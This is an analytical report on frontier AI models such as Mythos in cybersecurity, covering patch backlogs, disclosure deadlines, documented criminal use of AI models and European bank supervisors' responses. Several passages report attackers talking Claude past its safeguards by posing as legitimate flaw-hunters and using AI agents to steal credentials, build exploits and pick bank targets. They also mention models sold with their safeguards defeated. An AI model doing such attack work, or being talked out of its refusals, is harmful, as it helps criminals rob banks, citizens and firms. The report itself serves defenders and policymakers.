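A company can patch software it wrote itself, but it has to wait for the supplier to patch software it bought. Business customers of another Anthropic tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of this speed to the fact that they were working on their own code. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to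 other computer systems. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public, but many of those reported privately still had no fix in late November.

The wait is longer when one supplier depends on another. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of security code used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's maintainers patched it, but a router or camera that uses the library stays vulnerable until its maker builds the patched version into an update and the owner installs it. Either may be slow to act, and the maker may have gone out of business.

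The next step is testing. Other programs rely on the one being patched, so a careful company tries the patch on a copy of the system first, then installs it on a few machines, and keeps a way to return to the old version. Afterwards, staff check that payments still go through, printers still print and overnight jobs still finish. Legacy systems make all of this harder because there may be no spare copy to test on, the people who understood the system may have retired, and a factory or hospital may not be able to switch it off.

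Customers also face more of this work when their suppliers use the new models. One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its monthly totals to keep growing. Some customers will fall behind on installing them. The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) reports that in November of that year attackers were exploiting flaws in two products even though patches existed, and that CISA gave federal agencies until the 24th to install them. Cisco has access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but that does not protect customers who haven't installed its patches.

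### An illustrative backlog

As an invented example, suppose a team can safely fix 25 flaws a week and normally learns of 20, so it has no backlog. The company and its suppliers then begin using models like Mythos, and for ten weeks the team learns of 60 flaws a week. The backlog grows by 60 − 25 = 35 a week and reaches 350. When the number of new flaws falls back to 20 a week, the team can fix only five old ones a week, so it needs another 70 weeks to clear the backlog.

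| Illustrative team | Backlog after ten weeks | Further weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 fixes a week | 350 | 70 |
| 35 fixes a week | 250 | about 17 |
| 25 fixes a week, one in ten causing a new fault | 375 | 150 |

The time to clear the backlog depends on the team's spare capacity, which is much smaller than its total capacity. Ten more fixes a week triple the spare capacity, from 5 to 15, and cut the wait by three quarters. If the team rushes and one fix in ten creates a fault that it must then repair, it loses half its spare capacity and the wait grows. The example therefore counts only fixes that the team can make safely.

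Ranking flaws by severity makes a large backlog less dangerous. If ten of each week's 60 flaws are serious and the team always repairs those first, no serious flaw waits long. But if staff wrongly rate one of the ten as minor each week, up to ten serious flaws will be waiting among hundreds of minor ones by the end of the surge, some of them for months.

Anthropic's own queue has been growing much faster than the one in the example. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it had found over 29,000 candidates by early October, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November it had found nearly 9,000 more, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

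### Were the early fears overstated?

In a May report for Reuters, which the South African site TechCentral republished, AJ Vicens wrote that fears that Mythos would dramatically increase hacking looked overstated a month after the model's release. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance, but he thought governments' reactions went beyond what anyone knew about how such abilities would work in practice.

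An experienced vulnerability researcher who had early access to Mythos told Reuters that for months, if not years, AI had already been finding more bugs than people could handle. The researcher said the hard part was validating flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said that getting the most from Mythos took a lot of computing power and a good harness. He suggested that someone who had only ridden a bicycle would not get the best out of a Formula 1 car.

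These are good reasons to doubt that mass hacking would begin at once, but weaker reasons to think it would not come later. The same researcher said Mythos needed less careful instructions than earlier models, which makes it easier for unskilled people to use. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the remaining practical barriers to fall quickly.

The bottleneck in fixing flaws also favours attackers. They still need only one flaw that works, and they don't have to keep the victim's systems running while they use it. Slow repair therefore hinders defenders much more than it hinders criminals, and someone else may find a known flaw before defenders fix it.

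For this reason, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time that software makers have before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic now sees this happening more often, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found with another. In VulnCheck's figures, the number of findings marked as duplicates also rose, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, though such a sudden rise may partly reflect a change in record-keeping.

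A shorter deadline puts pressure on a slow maker, but if the maker misses it, attackers learn about a flaw that has no patch. Anthropic will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, but those are some of the systems where a long delay could do the most harm.

Attackers also benefit from the delay between a patch's release and its installation. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant have found an AI system exploiting already patched flaws with no human involvement.

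VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This is the sceptics' best evidence against the idea that attackers soon exploit every newly discovered flaw. But defenders had a head start on these flaws because Anthropic found them and told the software makers first. The count also can't include any flaws that criminals found themselves and kept secret.

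### Who gains in the long run

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier expects the world to become more dangerous in the short term but defenders to have the advantage eventually. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, attackers can't use it against an up-to-date copy of Firefox. As models get better at programming, they should also write code with fewer flaws, and developers will be able to find and fix most of the remaining flaws before releasing a product. Attackers would then be searching software that an equally capable model had already searched.

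In a related argument, Mozilla says attackers used to benefit from flaws that automated tools missed but a human expert could find. An attacker could spend months looking for one such flaw, while the software's maker had to protect the whole program. If a machine can find everything an expert can, the maker can realistically search the whole program too. Mozilla had not seen Mythos find any flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found, and it concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

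That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Mozilla was still finding flaws in May, and a browser gains new code all the time. The number of flaws is finite at any moment, but it falls only if programmers remove them faster than they add them. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws might increase as fast as the ability to find them. It plans to have models check each change as programmers make it, which seems more likely to reduce the number of flaws than repeatedly searching the finished product.

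The more serious objection is that much equipment never receives an update. Schneier acknowledges that some systems can't be patched and that the owners of many others don't bother. He also thinks finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing one. Later improvements in programming don't help equipment that nobody updates, and new patches can put it at greater risk, because each published patch helps attackers work out how to break into machines that don't have it.

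In the long run, the advantage probably belongs only to defenders who update their software. Browsers and large cloud services are likely to become safer. Old factory controls, cheap cameras and abandoned business programs may become easier targets for years, until their owners replace them. The Irish NCSC said in April that defenders had the advantage, but by May Schneier was arguing that other available models were comparable to Mythos, which would help both criminals and defenders without access to Mythos.

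### A large firm and a small one

A large firm that writes its own software has to find people to confirm, rank and repair flaws before it pays for a tool that finds more. Access is less of an obstacle than it was. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through a wider programme that also includes the Glasswing members. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using is a sensible place to start when ranking. Its deadlines bind only US federal agencies, but an Irish company can also repair those flaws first. Large firms can also help smaller ones. Joshi reports in *Banks race to patch new cyber vulnerabilities, and other cybersecurity news* that smaller banks were receiving warnings based on what larger banks had found.

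No firm can patch everything in time, so firms also need protection that doesn't depend on any one patch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both publish basic controls for this, including replacing unsafe default settings, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping detailed logs so that staff can spot an intruder and work out what happened. A second login check may stop a thief who has stolen a password, whether or not AI helped to steal it.

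A small Irish firm with no security staff, such as an accountant's office with eight employees, has little use for Mythos. It writes no software, so its suppliers confirm, rank and repair the flaws, and the office only has to install the fixes. Automatic updates install most of them. These updates occasionally break something, but an office that postpones them until somebody has time to test them will probably never install some of them. The office can also use the second login check and safer default settings, which should come first. Logs will help it less unless somebody reads them.

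Automatic updates can't fix equipment whose maker has stopped issuing patches. Somebody in the office needs to list its computers, router, printers and main programs, check which still receive updates, and replace the others or disconnect them from the internet. If a contractor looks after the computers, the owner should ask who installs urgent patches and how quickly. Otherwise the office may assume the contractor is installing them when the contractor is waiting to be asked.

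## What criminals have been observed doing with AI

Most of the public evidence about criminals' use of AI comes from companies that sell AI models or security products. These companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but they are also the ones who can see it happening. A company that runs a model can read what a criminal asked it to do. A security firm investigating a break-in usually has to work from the code and files left behind, and often can't tell which model the criminal used, if any.

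### A previously unknown flaw

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a joint plan by prominent criminal groups to attack many organisations at once using a zero-day. Their exploit got past the second login check in a popular free tool for administering computer systems, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

For the first time, Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. It had "high confidence" in this because the code contained long, tutorial-style explanations, a tidy textbook layout and a made-up severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have found it by hand and asked a model to write the code. Google's argument on this second point rests on the type of flaw. The programmer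 had built in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the login check. Conventional tools look for crashes and miss such contradictions, but a model that can follow what the programmer intended may notice them, as may a careful person.

Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and does not name another. *Google Blocks AI-Driven Cyberattack Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerability*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that they used Mythos. Software wrote the summary, and Google's account does not support that claim. The rest of the entry is about possible future risks to banks, so the software may have merged two stories. Mythos is also unlikely because only selected organisations had access to it, and they had had it for barely five weeks.

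Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. It told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals had made mistakes that probably hindered them. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and thought other zero-days developed with AI probably existed, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. He may well be right, but he was guessing about cases nobody had found. Google most often saw attackers using AI as other people do, to look things up and troubleshoot.

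### Fraud in Mexico

In July the security company Elastic described a gang robbing customers of Mexican banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. Tarre (2026) reports in *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico* that the gang appeared to have used a large language model to build much of its malicious software. The software watched a victim's computer for banking activity and steered the victim into a fraud the gang carried out by telephone. Elastic saw this as an example of criminals using AI in their daily work, not of AI attacking anyone by itself.

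The case involves much less impressive technology than Google's, but it harmed ordinary bank customers. Researchers described the same pattern that month in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), with hackers adding AI to existing methods instead of trying to automate a whole attack. The researchers thought restricted access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change tactics had held criminals back, but that all of these barriers were starting to fall. Underground markets were selling customised models and models with their safeguards already defeated.

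### What Anthropic saw on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most detailed evidence. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were espionage, including a Russian campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets, so they have little bearing on a claim about crime.

In the main criminal case, Anthropic suspects the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also gained access to an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging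 to about 200 of its customers. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

A Russian-speaking criminal stole data from hotel booking and financial technology companies and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one victim. The same person then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, looking for a way to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. The attempt at least shows that some criminals consider the newest models worth a lot of effort.

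A third case involved politics more than money. In the spring, a lone French-speaking attacker used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. The same attacker took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. Compared with Google's case, this is stronger evidence that AI-assisted exploits for unknown flaws had already reached victims.

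Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, so there is little doubt that the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or with Fable, its other top model line. Its monitoring could have missed some, and it can't see what criminals do with other companies' models. The attackers' identities are less certain, as the word "suspected" suggests.

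Anthropic also concludes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats this prominently. Experienced investigators made this judgement, but they had no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they show what some criminals managed to do but can't show how common it was.

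### The bank attacks of October and November

On 10 October the news site BleepingComputer reported attacks on South Korean banks, including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, that exposed customers' personal data and credit card information and caused some outages. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) summarises the report. The security firm CrowdStrike had found the attacker's files left open on the internet, and they matched the banks named in earlier reports. Nothing is known about the attacker except that he or she spoke Chinese.

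The references to Claude in the headlines were somewhat misleading. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for having a model do programming work, but people can also run it with other companies' models. CrowdStrike identified the main model in the attacker's Chinese-made hacking tool as DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also ran Claude Code with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and with Grok 4.6. It isn't clear whether a Claude model was involved. The files also contained no specific plan to make money, so this crime against banks was not obviously the work of a profit-seeking gang.

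CyberCartel is a gang with a long record of attacking financial institutions. On 21 October the AI security company Straiker published *CARLIY0S*, its research on the gang, which was also the basis of The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The gang had used Claude Sonnet and Opus, Grok, and a Kimi model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. It gave copies of Claude four roles, and they weighed up ways to attack, argued about targets and left the decision to a designated arbiter.

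Straiker worked from the gang's own scripts, settings and stolen data, so it probably identified the models correctly, although it sells protection against AI attacks and benefits from such a discovery. The damage is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says that the attackers stole passwords and customer data and got into individuals' bank accounts. But its headline says they stole from over 400 institutions, whereas Straiker says they attacked that many. The database that Straiker saw in September held 4,493 records, or at most about 11 per target on average. Either the database held only part of what the gang had stolen, or many of the 400 lost little or nothing.

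"Fully automate" also overstates the evidence. Tom's Hardware refers to little human input rather than none, and in the cases Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets and looked through what was stolen.

In November CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to computer incidents, warned that attackers were using AI to help them trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attacks abused the firms' trusted business procedures. The warning is more relevant to the claim about harm than a count of stolen passwords, because these attacks led to a loss of money.

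### How much of this was new

Soon after the October story, The Information's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* recalled security professionals' predictions in April that hackers would soon use models similar to Mythos, and said that time had come. This is true only if "similar" is used loosely, because the models that investigators have named in these cases are cheaper or less capable than Mythos, and anyone could pay to use most of them.

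Criminals were using AI in this way before Mythos. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort possibly 17 or more organisations within a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* describes an intrusion that began that December and lasted about a month. The attacker persuaded Claude that they were conducting a legitimate search for flaws, then took up to 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records.

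The 2026 cases continue a trend that was already well under way. Criminals now seem to hand more of the work to AI and to reach more victims in one operation, up from 17 organisations to about 200 through a single supplier. But these are a few striking cases that companies chose to publish, and a company that looks harder will find more. This doesn't make the warnings about Mythos wrong, because if criminals could do this with lesser models, they could presumably do more with better ones.

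### When an attack pays

A criminal who is in it for the money has reason to attack when the chance of success multiplied by the expected takings is greater than the cost:

p × V > C

Here p is the chance that one attempt works, V is what the criminal can expect to get from a successful attack, and C is the cost of an attempt.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing part of C. The bulletin, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, assumes that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At the prices of the time, those tokens would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much with other leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. With cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek, they could cost as little as $50 to $100.

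These prices are per attempt. AISI also allowed Mythos 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000. The bulletin gives no success rate for the cheapest models, which may be unable to complete most attacks, but the Korean case suggests they can still do real damage when a person directs them.

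In this invented example, a criminal could expect to get $8,000 from a successful attack on a small firm and $1 million from one on a large firm. Assuming for now that every model has a 5% chance of success against either, an attempt is worth $400 on average against the small firm and $50,000 against the large one. The table subtracts the midpoint of each cost range in the bulletin from these averages.

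| Model used for one attempt | Cost | Average result, small firm | Average result, large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $7,500 | loss of $7,100 | gain of $42,500 |
| Other leading model | $1,500 | loss of $1,100 | gain of $48,500 |
| Cheap model | $75 | gain of $325 | gain of $49,925 |

The large firm was worth attacking at any of these prices, so cheaper models make little difference to it. The small firm becomes worth attacking only when the cost drops below $400. A cheap model would probably succeed less than 5% of the time, but against this firm it needs to succeed only about once in a hundred attempts to cover its cost. Criminals would therefore have reason to use the best model they can get on rich targets, where raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% would be worth $100,000, and cheap models on the rest.

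The example leaves out labour, which probably matters more than the price of tokens. If each attempt took someone ten hours, valued at $50 an hour, the attack on the small firm would lose money again, by $175. Handing the work to AI agents removes most of that cost. People are still needed to negotiate with victims and launder the money, but only after an attack has worked.

Some criminals don't pay for the computing they use. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's access keys for an AI service, they used the victim's account to run their next attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The French-speaking attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. C is close to zero for these attackers, at least until the account's owner notices the charges.

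The same inequality shows why simple protection helps a small firm even if it isn't perfect. If a second login check cut the chance of success from 5% to 0.5%, the average attempt would bring in $40, less than even the cheap model costs. The check would do less to discourage a criminal using somebody else's account.

### Looking for the effect in the figures

If AI has made crime much more profitable, crime should eventually increase. The security firm NCC Group counts ransomware attacks each month, mostly from the victims that gangs name on their own websites. Its *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 748 attacks for April, 7% fewer than in March. Monthly counts were higher in 2026 than in 2025.

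April is a poor test of Mythos's effect because Anthropic announced the model on the 7th and few people had access to it. The month is more useful as a baseline for later ones. The rise since 2025 had already happened by April, and NCC Group attributed part of it to ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers rent their malicious software to other criminals. NCC Group considered Mythos's effect on actual attacks still unclear.

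Counts like this are rough even as a measure of ransomware. A gang may leave out a victim that pays quickly, and it may exaggerate. The Gentlemen, a gang that appeared in July 2025, claimed to have attacked the software company Adaptavist, which confirmed that someone had got in but disputed what they had taken. The gang accounted for 73 of April's 748 listings. The total can therefore change noticeably when one gang recruits well, splits up or gets arrested, even if AI plays no part.

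*Most Irish businesses hit with cyberattacks in last year, survey says* (Irish Times, 29 July 2026) reports that a third of the Irish firms surveyed had suffered more than three attacks, and that a similar share had lost revenue and faced legal bills. Yet 95% were confident that they could detect and contain a breach. If these percentages all refer to the same group of firms, at least a quarter of the group had lost revenue but were still confident.

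The survey's reliability depends on who paid for it, how they chose the firms, how many answered and what they counted as an attack. A firm could report dozens of attacks if it counts every fake invoice its staff deleted, or none if it counts only successful break-ins. A sponsor that sells security products would gain from the broader definition. Timing is also a problem, because even if the survey year ran right up to publication, about eight of its twelve months came before the Mythos announcement.

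Neither source records whether the attackers used AI, so neither can isolate its effect. Aldasoro and colleagues make the same point about breach data, which tend to include the type of incident but not the tools used, partly because attackers don't report themselves. Even a count of crimes involving AI would include some that the same people would have committed without it. Conversely, if AI made criminals more capable while defenders patched faster, the number of attacks might hardly change, and AI would seem to have had no effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar groups of criminals with and without AI, or investigating a random sample of attacks in detail every year.

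### Phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws

The cases above largely support the objection in RTÉ's analysis that many successful attacks don't need a zero-day. The criminals in Google's case needed valid passwords to use their zero-day, most of the intrusions in the ShinyHunters case began with stolen credentials, and the Mexican gang completed its frauds by telephone.

CrowdStrike (2026) found that intrusions in which a person worked directly at the keyboard rose 43% at financial institutions worldwide over two years, with attackers exploiting accounts and identities that the institutions trusted. The latest data run to March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so the increase came before Mythos. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the people at the keyboard may also have been using AI, but the figures give no reason to think that criminals were waiting for an AI that could find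 zero-days.

The objection is a good argument against the idea that Mythos-class exploits are driving crime, but a weaker one against the claim that AI is making crime worse. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran an automated search of 1.8 million phone apps for login details that developers had left in them by mistake. Criminals have long used stolen credentials to break into systems, but no gang would have searched that many apps by hand. Anthropic itself considers faster, broader work at every stage of an attack a bigger danger than the mass production of exploits.

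Aldasoro and colleagues report that the number of critical vulnerabilities published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. Some of that increase reflects a larger software industry and more people looking for flaws, but it still gives criminals more known ones to try.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, questions whether attackers' technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are. Anthropic shared part of the study with the telecoms group Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. A gang that uses stolen passwords against 200 companies in a weekend may do more harm than an expert with one brilliant exploit. Most Irish firms should therefore probably expect criminals with AI to use the kinds of attack the firms have already faced, but more often and with fewer spelling mistakes.

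## What financial supervisors concluded about the risk to banks

Financial supervisors were among the first authorities to act on Mythos, and they acted before they had seen criminals use it. Banks hold other people's money and have to move it on time every day. Many still run legacy systems, and they buy cloud services, operating systems and payment software from the same few suppliers, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) adds that banks may spend less on protection than society needs, because a bank pays for its own losses in an outage but not for most of the harm to others. The note gives the personal views of International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff.

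Supervisors also had the powers and staff to act quickly. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had prioritised cyber risk for several years. By late April, Verena Ross, who chairs the EU's securities regulator, was already contacting firms to assess their defences, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

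In a speech on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), Frank Elderson of the ECB argued that finance is among the best-prepared sectors, and that this had pushed many attackers towards easier victims. Worldwide, finance and insurance rank about fourth among industries by number of attacks, below public administration, health care and technology. The early reaction is therefore not evidence that banks are the weakest targets.

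### How a software flaw could lead to a run on banks

Suppose criminals write an exploit for a program that several banks use and lock one bank's systems before it installs the patch. Its customers can't pay by card or see their balances, and it can't send the payments it owes to other banks. Say it owes a second bank €500 million at noon, and the second bank planned to use that money to pay €400 million to a third. If the second bank has only €100 million in cash, then even though it wasn't attacked, it must find another €300 million by the end of the day.

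A bank left short of money by a technical failure can normally borrow from other banks or the central bank, which contains the problem. It can spread if lenders can't tell which banks are sound, or if customers start moving their deposits. The technical failure becomes a financial one when a bank loses deposits so quickly that it has to sell assets or borrow at a higher cost.

These steps have some research behind them. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites Kotidis and Schreft, who studied a real attack and found that attacks on banks' technology suppliers can disrupt payments and leave banks short of cash. It also cites work by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas that links attacks on small banks to deposit outflows. Customers may move their money to a bank that only seems safer.

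The Spanish central bank considers isolated incidents unlikely to threaten financial stability. It thinks a crisis would require severe, prolonged attacks on several banks at the same time, or on a supplier that many banks use.

Shared suppliers make simultaneous failures much more likely. In an invented example, ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are unrelated, the chance that three or more banks have one in the same month is less than 0.1%. But suppose half of each bank's risk comes from one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing in a month and takes all ten banks down when it does. Each bank's own risk is still about 2%, but the chance of three or more outages rises to about 1%, more than ten times as high. A bank that looked only at its own risk would see no difference, so there is good reason for someone to assess all ten together.

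Payments can also stop without any loss of confidence, even at a financially strong bank. In 2023 ransomware hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government debt. To meet its obligations, the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick. Adrian and colleagues cite technical failures in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025 as evidence that such disruption can spread to core markets.

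None of these events became a financial crisis, so they are much better evidence for the early steps of the route than for the last one. Elderson said in June that no cyber incident had yet threatened the survival of a major bank or caused a shock to the whole system. In his example of AI-assisted crime, criminals used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers and take out loans, which cost one bank millions. That crime involved no software flaw.

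### What the ECB asked banks to do

In his May interview, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), Elderson called Mythos a "game-changer in cybersecurity" and said that such abilities would probably spread soon. He told euro area banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He said they should search their systems for flaws with the AI tools they already had, and fix minor flaws immediately rather than on a slower cycle, because a model can combine several of them into a serious attack.

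He suggested that they watch what banks with access were doing. In the United States, those banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

The advice on minor flaws is hard to follow literally, since a team that treats every flaw as urgent still has to decide which to fix first. In *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, warns that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to either stay exposed for longer or test the patches less and risk causing an outage itself.

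The ECB brought banks together in the last week of May, the same week as the Irish Times explainer, to discuss the new models and how to respond. It then wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines.

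The letter sets out more practical priorities than the interview. Banks should start with equipment that attackers can reach from the internet, then move to cloud systems and their own data centres, paying particular attention to critical internal systems. They should also patch faster, monitor their networks more closely and check that suppliers can keep up. Over the longer term, Buch wanted them to replace legacy systems, or protect those they couldn't replace, and to divide up their networks so that intruders couldn't move freely. She advised them to assume that attackers would get past the outer defences, and to rehearse for ransomware, widespread zero-day attacks and the loss of a cloud service.

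To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027. It also offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. It will compare the banks' plans and share its conclusions with them.

In November, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. Supervisors look for shortcomings, so finding some at almost every bank is weak evidence of how serious they are. The poor scores are more worrying. The ECB had also tested in 2024 how 109 banks would cope with a severe attack. Banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the problems it found, but that had taken about two years, and an attacker with a good model may need only hours to turn a published patch into an exploit.

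The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers, calls the banking sector sound, and its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes banks as well placed to absorb shocks. This makes it less likely that a long outage would cause a bank to fail. Financial strength does much less to prevent the outage itself, because capital can't restart a payment system. That may be why the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, still named AI-amplified cyber threats as her biggest immediate concern for global finance, as EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reports.

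### Why some supervisors were more worried than others

Adrian and colleagues worry mainly about scale. They expect AI to make familiar attacks faster, more frequent and broader, so that a weakness in common software affects many institutions at once. Buch's letter says much the same.

The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It also concluded that attackers would probably gain more than defenders in the short to medium term.

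Banco de España had been calmer in the spring. It saw no evidence of an immediate threat to the financial system, warned against alarmism and considered the balance between attack and defence uncertain. It also noted that nobody had fully checked Anthropic's account of Mythos. AISI's April tests partly filled that gap.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Banco de España assessed whether a threat to the whole system already existed, while the ESRB assessed whether the risk had risen. In a comparison with quantum computing, Banco de España also rated the probability that the AI risk will materialise as high and gave a period of one to three years.

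Supervisors differ over whether attackers or banks gain first from new AI models. The ESRB argues in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while banks have to wait for patches and test them. This seems the better guess for the next year or two, given how slowly software makers have repaired the flaws that Mythos found, but nobody has measured how much each side has gained.

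These judgements rest on less data than their wording suggests. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and its estimate that intruders now need an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromise to others. Both figures are based on data from before Mythos appeared.

The ESRB relies partly on AISI's results from The Last Ones, a network with no staff defending it. Models from the end of 2025 completed an average of only 34% of that network. The ESRB describes three scenarios of increasing severity but assigns no likelihood to any of them. Banco de España used Anthropic's documents and academic studies of earlier attacks.

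The ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, published in November 2026, found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler security tests within four months of its release, though only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so criminals could obtain them too.

The study's record of attacks is less useful for judging crime. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) explains that the database covers publicly reported attacks that are political or involve critical infrastructure, and omits much of the ransomware that criminals use to make money. The database's compilers also broadened their inclusion rules in February 2023, which may account for part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

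Supervisors inspect banks, read their incident reports and hear about problems that no bank would publish. Their opinion of how well banks would cope therefore deserves more weight than their opinion of what the models can do, which they based largely on the same public tests everyone else used.

Supervisors can't yet tell, even from their private figures, whether Mythos made a difference. The number of cyber incidents banks reported to the ECB rose sharply up to the end of 2024, but new EU rules then changed what banks had to report, so the 2025 figures aren't comparable with earlier ones.

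The European warnings are also not independent of one another. The ECB's president chairs the ESRB, and the warning the ESRB adopted on 25 June already describes the letter the ECB sent on 7 July. The governors of the national central banks, including Spain's and Ireland's, have votes on the ESRB's board. Supervisors also tend to get more blame for missing a crisis than for warning too early. Their agreement gives banks good reason to fix their weaknesses, but it adds little to the evidence that criminals are about to exploit them.

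### Does DORA assume slower attackers?

The rules that interrupted the ECB's figures are those of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. They are also the basis for Buch's letter, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). DORA already covered most of what the letter asks for:

- **Testing.** Banks must test their systems regularly. The more important ones must also let specialists attack their live systems using the methods of real attackers, normally at least once every three years.
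- **Incident reporting.** Banks must report major incidents to their supervisors, including technical failures with no attacker behind them. They normally have to send the first notice within 24 hours of noticing the problem.
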